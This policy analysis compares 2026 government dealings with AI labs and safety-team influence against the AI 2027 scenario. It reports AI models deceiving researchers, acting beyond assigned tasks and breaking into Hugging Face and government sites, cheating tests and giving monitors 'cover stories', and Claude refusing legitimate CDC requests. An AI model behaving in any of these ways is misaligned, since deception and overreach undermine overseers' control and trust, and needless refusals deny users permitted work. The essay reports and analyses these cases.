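In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

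From December to early March, Amodei exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough and a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

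Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" when he met Amodei on 24 February, but said that the Pentagon's other vendors would never hold a veto over it. Elected governments normally decide how their armies fight, and a supplier that reserves decisions for itself takes some of that power. But a promise to obey the law doesn't answer Amodei's point about surveillance, because he worried that it might be legal.

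### The ultimatum and the ban

At the end of the meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. That second threat implied that the military needed Claude, which is hard to reconcile with labelling the company too dangerous to buy from.

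The scenario's officials also plan to use the Defense Production Act, but not until August 2027, and they want to help OpenBrain by taking its competitors' data centres. Hegseth threatened to use it against a leading lab 18 months earlier, over two clauses in a contract, but didn't do so.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Trump wrote that if the company was unhelpful during that time, he would "use the Full Power of the Presidency to make them comply", with civil and criminal consequences.

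Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and added a boycott. He wrote that no company that does business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would bar a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to write its advertisements.

Some agencies cut off access that day. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible, and the agency in charge of nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. Anthropic estimated that if the measures stayed in force, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars overall in 2026. The government offered the court no evidence against those figures.

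### The Pentagon's reasons

The official justification is a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the decision. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that the model might contain hidden biases or "backdoors", and that its performance could drift. He also accused the company of demanding a role in approving operations and of becoming hostile in the press.

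The technical part of the government's case held up poorly in court. Once Anthropic has delivered a model, it can't access, alter or shut it down, and the model doesn't change by itself. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test it before anyone uses it in operations. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

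The complaint about an approval role was better founded. According to Michael, Anthropic said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. A commander with minutes to act might reasonably refuse to depend on that call. That is a good reason to buy from another company, which nobody disputed the Pentagon was free to do, but a much weaker reason to call Anthropic a potential saboteur.

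A model's training can also make it refuse lawful requests, even if the contract permits them. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some legitimate prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners worked on a fix. This is probably the best technical argument for the Pentagon's worry, but it applies to every lab that trains its models to refuse some requests.

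The government's behaviour is hard to reconcile with fear of sabotage. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei updated contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two different laws. Anthropic therefore had to challenge him in two courts, and it filed both cases on 9 March.

| | 2010 law on defence purchases | 2018 law on federal supply chains |
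|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or "subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, or conduct that would "otherwise manipulate" a system so as to deny or disrupt its operation |
| First ruling | For Anthropic, 26 March | Against a pause, 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2–1, 25 September |
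| Position in late November | The court has blocked the designation, the boycott and the federal ban | The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems; Anthropic wants a rehearing |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction after 17 days. According to Breaking Defense (2026), she wrote that the record strongly suggested the government's stated reasons were "pretextual" and its real motive was retaliation. Axios' *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had argued that the online posts by Trump and Hegseth had no legal standing and so did no irreparable harm. This defence is odd, because agencies had started to obey the orders within hours. The injunction only restored the earlier situation. Lin (2026) specified that the Pentagon didn't have to use Claude and could move to other suppliers by lawful means.

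In AI 2027, the courts are too slow to matter to OpenBrain. Anthropic, however, used a court to stop the executive branch and got most of what it wanted in under three weeks. A lab with a legal claim against the government evidently has more options than in the scenario.

The Washington court, by contrast, refused to suspend the designation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges did so even though they expected the company to suffer some irreparable harm. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They did agree to hear the case quickly.

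At the hearing in May, two of the three judges worried that AI models are unpredictable. "This is a fundamental black box," said Judge Neomi Rao, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen Henderson, called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" and saw no evidence of malice.

Lin's August order made her ruling final. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had not given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. The boycott had no basis in the 2010 law, which covers only purchases for certain sensitive systems. Anthropic lost one argument, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using its products.

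Four weeks later, the Washington court reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The judges in the majority took seriously the possibility that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail.

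The central question in the case was whether the 2018 law covers only suppliers who intend harm. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The law lists sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, then adds anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system in order to "deny" its use. Anthropic argued that the whole list describes enemies. The majority interpreted the words separately, reading "manipulate" as to operate or control skilfully and "deny" as to decline to grant. Neither definition requires bad intent, so the ruling depended on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

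Henderson objected that this makes any supplier willing to enforce a contract a certain threat, rather than a possible one, if the Pentagon finds the contract unreasonable. That seems right about the consequences, since under the majority's definitions a software company that openly limits how customers may use its product is manipulating a system to deny its use. CCIA's alarm is predictable because the trade association filed a brief on Anthropic's side, but 17 former officials from both parties also warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*.

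Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different laws. Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the court had not answered by 20 November. In the Lawfare article *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the court will agree to a rehearing. The prediction is based on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed panels that had sided with the executive, which is limited evidence for a forecast.

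Even if Anthropic wins in court, the Pentagon may not return as a customer. In early March the Pentagon gave its units 180 days, until about the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 11 September Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the last classified work was about to move. It is less clear whether the $200 million contract was cancelled. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation, but the government argued before Lin that nobody had terminated the company's federal contracts yet.

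### OpenAI's deal and Anthropic's new model

Within hours of the break between the Pentagon and Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that leaked in early March. He also wrote that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were telling people was "just straight up lies". Amodei was attacking a competitor that had just taken his customer, so his description deserves less weight.

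The content of that safety layer matters for the comparison with AI 2027. If OpenAI got roughly the limits that Anthropic had asked for, the Pentagon objected to Anthropic more than to the limits, and Lin's finding of retaliation looks stronger. If the layer didn't restrict any lawful use, the Pentagon was enforcing the same rule on everyone. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

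OpenAI's relations with the Pentagon fit the scenario fairly well, but Anthropic's plainly don't, probably in large part because the real labs were so close to each other. In the scenario, OpenBrain's lead makes it hard to replace, so officials have to work with it. Hegseth told Amodei that he had "many other vendors to choose from", and he was right. If the top labs are only a month or two apart, the government can punish one of them without losing much.

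The government's dealings with Anthropic over Claude Mythos Preview support this explanation. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before it gave outsiders access to the model in April, weeks after the ban. On 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on it. According to news reports around that time, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos, and the White House budget office was drawing up rules for other agencies. Mythos was well ahead of its rivals at hacking, and the government became keen to discuss that subject with Anthropic while still fighting the company in two courts.

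This closely matches OpenBrain's demonstration of Agent-2 to officials, though it came ten months earlier than in the scenario and from a single named lab. The scenario did not include a government asking a company for its best hacking model and also calling that company a security risk.

### Access before release

Until June 2026, the federal government saw new models mainly by agreement. CAISI made testing agreements with developers in May. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that builds on such arrangements and adds national security agencies to them. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* describes how it is meant to work. (WilmerHale is a law firm that represents Anthropic.)

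1. National security agencies draw up classified benchmarks to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before public release.
4. The government may extend early access to "trusted partners" that it selects, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

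The order also sets up a voluntary clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where companies and agencies would find and fix security flaws. It does not impose licensing, compulsory safety tests or a government veto, and developers still choose their launch dates. The order was a noticeable change of direction for an administration that had spent a year and a half removing rules on AI.

Thirty days is much longer than the week OpenBrain allows outside evaluators. But the period comes before a public release, so the order may not cover a model used only internally, just as OpenBrain's promise to UK AISI doesn't. A developer can choose to include a model still under development, but OpenBrain wouldn't want to.

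The scheme may also be less voluntary than it sounds. WilmerHale expects parts of it to become purchasing standards and contract terms over time. A lab that had seen Anthropic lose its military business in March had an obvious reason to volunteer in June, even though the order contained no threats.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after the administration signed an order that gave the government no veto over launches, Anthropic announced that it was disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had launched three days earlier. It did so because the government had ordered it to suspend access for anyone who was not a US national.

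The government didn't publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* infers that it was probably an "is-informed" letter, based on press reports that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had issued it. Under a 2018 export control law, the Commerce Department can use such a letter to tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may help develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent these letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. They are secret, quick to issue and addressed to one recipient, and they need no new regulation.

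A typical letter stops a company from selling certain goods to certain buyers, but this one covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States. Export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, but Just Security calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. On its face, it barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the company's newest models.

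American customers also lost access, although the order didn't require it. Anyone could sign up for Fable 5, and an online service can't easily check which of its users are US nationals, so shutting it off for everyone was presumably the only quick way to comply. Mythos 5 users would have been easier to check because the model went to a short list of organisations, but many of these were abroad and the American ones employ foreigners.

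The government's reasons are known mainly through Anthropic, which said that officials were concerned about reported jailbreaks. Anthropic also said the weaknesses were minor and common to other models, though it had an interest in saying so. Given UK AISI's early progress against Fable 5's safeguards, the officials' concern had some basis.

Jailbreaks explain the suspension of Fable 5 better than that of Mythos 5. Anthropic had already removed the cybersecurity safeguards from Mythos 5 for its partners, so they didn't need a jailbreak to use it for hacking. The order makes more sense for that model if officials feared it would help with biological or chemical weapons. That would also fit the law, which is about weapons of mass destruction, whereas the legal basis looks much weaker if the concern was hacking.

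Just Security also found it unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic. If other labs' models had similar weaknesses, a neutral rule would have covered them. Some people suspected that Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon had spread to Commerce, though no public evidence shows this. Just Security offers a more ordinary explanation, which is that an administration rejecting general safety rules for AI may have no emergency option except a private letter to one company.

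The government withdrew the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

In AI 2027, clearance rules shut out some of OpenBrain's non-American staff in May 2027. The June 2026 order also divided a real lab's staff by nationality, eleven months earlier. But the scenario's rule is meant to keep out spies after a theft, and Americans continue the work. The real order was more like a product recall. It apparently concerned what customers could do with a finished product, lasted 18 days, and shut out Americans as well.

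Lin's finding that the government punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety makes FutureSearch's comparison with OpenBrain's ousted "AI safety sympathizers" seem more plausible. But the Washington court didn't accept that finding, so this part of the forecast shouldn't be considered confirmed.

### The position in December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December, none of which was law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The June executive order did not include that power, but the government exercised it for 18 days through the export order, which relied on another law.

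The proposals differ in how far they go beyond that. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause. These evaluators would be the closest equivalent yet to the officials who work inside OpenBrain in the AI 2027 scenario, but there would be a large difference, because Congress would have sent them there under a public law.

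None of the three would override stronger state laws, and the states now put pressure on the labs, which AI 2027 hardly considers. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations. If the case goes ahead, California's lawyers could demand internal records that neither METR nor the public has seen.

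As the scenario predicted for this period, the government has not nationalised any lab. It also has no formal project to build AGI, and investors and managers still run the companies. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act came closest to direct control, but it would have forced the company to supply a product, not to hand over its weights or management.

AI 2027 correctly predicted military contracts, official interest in hacking and growing government power over the labs, but it expected all of them later than they happened. It was also wrong about what would trigger government coercion, which in the scenario is the Chinese theft. In reality, Anthropic wanted the government's business but would not accept every condition, and the government turned against it over a disagreement about surveillance and weapons. No lab in the scenario refuses the Pentagon, perhaps because a company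 racing to superintelligence with a single powerful patron would never risk it.

The conflict may also have made nationalisation less likely for now. The Pentagon found that it could drop a leading supplier and have its classified work running on other companies' models within about seven months, so the government has little need to own a lab. That would change if one company's model were so far ahead that officials couldn't replace it, as was apparently the case with Mythos in April.

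## Insiders' accounts: how much influence safety teams had

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team loses the most important arguments, and the public finds out only through a leaked memo. Safety staff at the real labs had more influence at least once in 2026, when OpenAI dropped a planned launch after its researchers objected. But within about a month of that decision, a researcher quit Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and the employee who had led the writing of its safety reports resigned.

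Whether safety staff sound worried or satisfied is a poor guide to their influence. Better evidence is whether they delayed, changed or stopped something the company would otherwise have done, whether they kept their people, computing power and standing, and whether they could tell outsiders about a problem without losing their jobs. The first is often hard to establish because the company may have had other reasons to do what the safety team wanted. For example, it may have held back a model because customers would have hated it.

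### The launch OpenAI called off

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model didn't follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, and acted beyond the tasks they had given it.

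On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it was holding the model back because of its researchers' concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026). OpenAI had to weigh the model's increased persistence at finishing tasks against its unauthorised behaviour.

This is probably the best public evidence that safety staff at a frontier lab stopped a specific decision. The company is named, the model was close to launch, and OpenAI itself gave the researchers' objections as the reason. OpenAI's rivals were also close behind, and OpenBrain's leaders refuse to stop in that situation.

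The decision may not have hurt OpenAI much, though. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models the week before, so it had plenty of new products to sell. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on public sale by early December. An agent that ignores instructions and opens apps without permission is also a bad product, regardless of one's views on AI risk. And OpenAI made the announcement a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while the industry was under pressure over rogue agents.

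A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". A training pause potentially sets a lab back more than a cancelled launch, because it delays the next model as well as the current one. But the pause followed OpenAI's disclosure that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by getting into government websites without authorisation. The company's restrictions in July and August had also come after something went wrong, so it's hard to tell how much the safety team's arguments would have achieved without an incident.

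OpenAI also hasn't said whether its staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra after the cancellation. This matters for the comparison with AI 2027, where OpenBrain's safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4 internally, a much harder request to grant than cancelling a launch.

### Promises the labs rewrote

A safety team with a written rule can point to it instead of having to win the same argument before every launch. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a strong rule, a promise to pause training if the company's safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Foxxelabs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure* quotes a description of the replacement as a "nonbinding safety framework" that the company says "can and will change".

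Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping wouldn't help anyone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The new version still provides for a delay, but only if Anthropic's leaders think the company is leading the race and the risk of catastrophe is significant. The top labs are at most a couple of months apart, so Anthropic's leaders could nearly always argue that it wasn't clearly ahead. The condition would have applied to OpenBrain, which is plainly ahead, but its leaders make the same argument about a rival two months behind.

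Holden Karnofsky, who works on safety policy at Anthropic and had long argued for such frameworks, publicly took significant responsibility for the rewrite and defended it, so it was not simply a defeat for the company's safety staff. The rewrite also added regular risk reports and the security roadmap, which give outsiders more to criticise, as METR did with the February report. Still, safety staff who want a pause now have to persuade the executives that it is worthwhile, whereas before they could argue that the company had already promised one.

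OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, the month AI 2027 came out. Its revised Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. There is no public sign that OpenAI has used the clause.

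Google DeepMind tightened at least one rule in September 2025, when it extended its framework's safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. It reasoned that such use can be dangerous even if the model isn't released.

It was unclear whether xAI had much of a safety function at all. The company published a draft safety framework in February 2025, missed its own deadline for revising it and released a fuller version in August. In February 2026 a former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" there. Elon Musk replied that safety is everyone's job at xAI, not a separate department's. A department at least has a head who can object to a launch, as Jain's did at OpenAI, though a healthy company could also work the way Musk described.

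### Teams and resources

OpenAI has dissolved at least three teams concerned with the long-term risks of AI. It disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders resigned, and the AGI Readiness team that October. In February 2026, Platformer reported that OpenAI had also disbanded the Mission Alignment team, which had six or seven people. OpenAI described this as the kind of reorganisation that happens in a fast-moving company, and the team's leader became the company's "chief futurist". In each case, OpenAI moved the remaining staff or their work to other teams.

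A reorganisation is weak evidence by itself, because safety researchers who sit with the people training a model may have more influence than a separate team that hears about the model late. A team's resources are better evidence. In 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, but Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never got close to that amount. No lab publishes comparable figures today. If Anthropic carries out its proposal to report how it divides its computing power, outsiders could at least check whether the share for safety work is growing.

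Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, left in February 2026. She wrote in the New York Times that she no longer believed the company wanted to support her work on two dangers, according to HeraldNet. These were technology that manipulates people who use it for free and technology that benefits only the few who can pay. Both worries are about OpenAI's business model more than about a model escaping control. Around the same time, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned to study poetry. He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but didn't describe a decision that those values had failed to govern.

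### Coxon's resignation and Anthropic's reply

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September got far more attention. He announced it in seven posts on X, which had reached more than 100 million people by the next day, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

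Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, sets out Coxon's argument more carefully than most of the coverage did. Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, though he didn't claim it was fake. He thought researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making such a decision alone.

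He worked on pretraining, though, helping to make the models more capable. His account is good evidence of what at least one such researcher thought of the race, but he wasn't on the safety team and may not have known which arguments it won. He also had less to gain from leaving than some sceptics assumed. Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, reports that Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested, when the company was about to go public.

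Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to the resignation by writing that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10%. He thought the company was doing what it could, but admitted that it did "not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence. He considered current models low-risk. His estimate is one researcher's judgement about future systems, and nobody can test it. His remark about the missing plan is more useful evidence because he is in a position to know whether one exists.

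Amodei then wrote that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) points out that Amodei also published a plan under which the company would keep building. OpenBrain's management, by contrast, tells "naysayers" that the burden of proof is on them. Anthropic's staff can evidently say alarming things in public, and the chief executive will even agree. But if the work continues anyway, they don't necessarily have more influence than employees who are told to prove their concerns.

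In the AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2027, worried researchers at OpenBrain ask the joint committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. The CEO "feigns neutrality" and proposes extra safety training and monitoring that would let the company continue at almost full speed. A leader like that is hard for outsiders to tell apart from one whom the safety team has persuaded, unless they look at what the leader gives up.

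### Robinson's resignation and Bengio's advice

David Robinson was better placed than Coxon to judge how OpenAI handles safety before a launch. He had spent three and a half years there and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an Atlantic essay published on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care.

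He mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's name for releasing models, looking for problems and improving safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this method, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow with the systems. He wanted labs to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, where several independent layers of protection stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. He didn't think new laws alone would fix the problem.

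OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. It had called off GPT-6.1 Astra only days before. That cancellation doesn't refute Robinson's complaint, because a company can catch one bad model and still have a process that will miss another. But his essay criticizes the company's habits, with the Hugging Face break-in as the main example. It doesn't show that executives overruled a safety team that had asked them to stop a particular launch.

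On 8 October the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio went further in an essay called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Whether this is good advice depends largely on how much influence people have if they stay. If the researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra had already left, OpenAI might well have launched it. But a safety team that occasionally wins an argument about a release may make it easier for the company to recruit, raise money and continue the race. Hubinger agrees with much of the criticism but has so far stayed.

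### Penalties for talking

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. They were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI confirmed the departures. Its investigation found that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to a statement in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

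OpenAI didn't disclose what the information was or who received it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) found no statement from the researchers in the press coverage either. They may have passed on details of how OpenAI trains its models, in which case any company serious about protecting its secrets would have had to act, as the security standards discussed earlier practically require. But if they passed on evidence of a danger that the company was playing down, the dismissals would discourage the people most likely to notice the next danger.

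The law probably would not have helped them in either case. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a critical risk to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but it doesn't cover disclosures to a private safety group. OpenAI had also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. He said the document was a set of ideas about safety and security that he had shared with outside researchers for feedback.

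In early 2026, Ryan Beiermeister lost her job in OpenAI's safety division after complaining, according to HeraldNet. The Wall Street Journal reported that she had opposed a plan to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised, and she disputes the reason it gave for dismissing her.

Former employees seem freer to criticise AI labs than they used to be. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, a year before he published AI 2027. In 2026 Coxon and Robinson both attacked their former employers within days of leaving, and neither company is known to have retaliated.

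### From the staff letter to the chief executives

Employees also tried to act together. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 people who worked at AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately pacing" automated AI development. Safety teams are small, so many of the signatories must have worked on other things. Their appeal to the government suggests that they didn't expect their employers to slow down alone.

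In September Amodei called for a slowdown himself, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law requiring frontier labs to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block dangerous training runs. After building a much stronger model, a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause. In November, Mills reported that Altman had also praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on development.

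The staff letter may have contributed to this. Amodei's title closely echoes it, and his call came within about two months of it. But in that time the public also learned that both companies' agents had broken into real systems, and Coxon's posts reached an enormous audience. Any of these could have influenced the chief executives, and so could the hope of shaping a law that was coming anyway. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the big labs would use the rules to shut out smaller competitors.

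The wait of 60 to 90 days is the part that would set the labs back most, because it would interrupt the feedback loop in which one model speeds up work on its successor. It could also be the easiest test of whether the leaders mean what they say, since any of them could adopt such a wait voluntarily. None is known to have done so. They would presumably answer, as Anthropic does about its scaling policy, that a lab that waits alone just falls behind.

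In 2026 the heads of the leading labs asked for rules that would slow their own companies too, which AI 2027 didn't anticipate. In its scenario, US companies that have fallen behind push for regulation in July 2027 to slow OpenBrain, and OpenBrain's friends in the White House protect it.

### What employees told Axios

Mills's report for Axios on 24 November 2026 is the broadest account so far of the arguments inside Anthropic and OpenAI. More than two dozen people familiar with those debates told Mills that many employees no longer thought the companies' strongest unreleased models were safe to release. The models had improved so quickly in mathematics, science, hacking and AI research that staff found them difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

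Mills's sources gave two technical reasons for this. Reinforcement learning rewards models for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to pass, including by bypassing their safeguards. The newest internal models also write down less of their reasoning, which makes cheating harder to catch, and the sources said that some had produced a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher expected models smarter than people to be able to "trick us successfully". UK AISI's published tests also suggest that newer models write down less of their reasoning, though they can't confirm what the sources said about unreleased models.

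Employees disagreed about whether researchers could fix these problems. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models*, lists three options under debate:

- keep future frontier models for internal use only
- sell narrower products that give outsiders limited access to them
- stop training more powerful models

Neither company had announced that it would do any of these. Employees at several frontier companies told Mills that their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profits first.

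OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models as well as what it releases. In the same reply, Anthropic mentioned delaying a model's pre-training for security.

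Anthropic's objection to the internal-only option is strong. Keeping a model in-house protects the public from people who would misuse it, but does little about a model that sabotages the research it is helping with. It would also remove the customers and outside researchers who now find some of the faults. If the staff who favour this option won, the result would look a lot like OpenBrain in January 2027, although some of these staff are apparently worried about safety, whereas OpenBrain's leaders use it as an excuse.

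The report is weakened by its reliance on anonymous sources, some of whom work outside the two companies. Two dozen people can't establish what "many employees" believe at companies with thousands of staff. Safety researchers who think their company is heading for disaster also have more reason to call a journalist than those whose advice the company follows, and evidence from resignations is biased in the same way.

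But employees who lost an argument and stayed may keep quiet to protect their shares, access or chance of winning next time. Companies also choose which of the safety teams' wins to publicise, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. The public record therefore probably misses many small wins for safety staff and many quiet defeats, and outsiders can't tell which are more common.

### OpenBrain's safety team beside the real ones

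| In AI 2027 | Closest real event | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Management puts the burden of proof on critics, April 2027 | Amodei agrees with most of Coxon's criticism, September 2026 | Anthropic's leader accepts the danger but keeps building |
| "AI safety sympathizers" lose access or their jobs for fear they will talk, May 2027 | OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers, reported October 2026 | OpenAI accuses them of having already shared information |
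| The safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4, September 2027 | OpenAI drops the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's staff stopped a release, and internal use may have continued |
| Someone leaks the team's memo to the press, October 2027 | More than two dozen people talk to Axios, November 2026 | Axios published no internal document and identified no single model as the problem |

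The dismissals look most like the scenario, but outsiders also know the least about them. They don't amount to a purge of sympathisers. Hubinger has said more alarming things in public than most people at any lab, and he still led Anthropic's alignment work afterwards. By its own account, OpenAI punished people for sharing information rather than for their opinions.

OpenBrain's secrecy also makes its safety team weaker than the real ones. Outside the company, only a few dozen officials and some spies know the full extent of what Agent-2 can do, so the safety team has hardly anyone to appeal to until the leak in October 2027. Real safety staff can resign in front of an audience of millions, which includes the small group of researchers their employers need to recruit from. In the scenario, OpenBrain's employees use that kind of power only once, when their strong protests persuade the White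 House not to replace the CEO.

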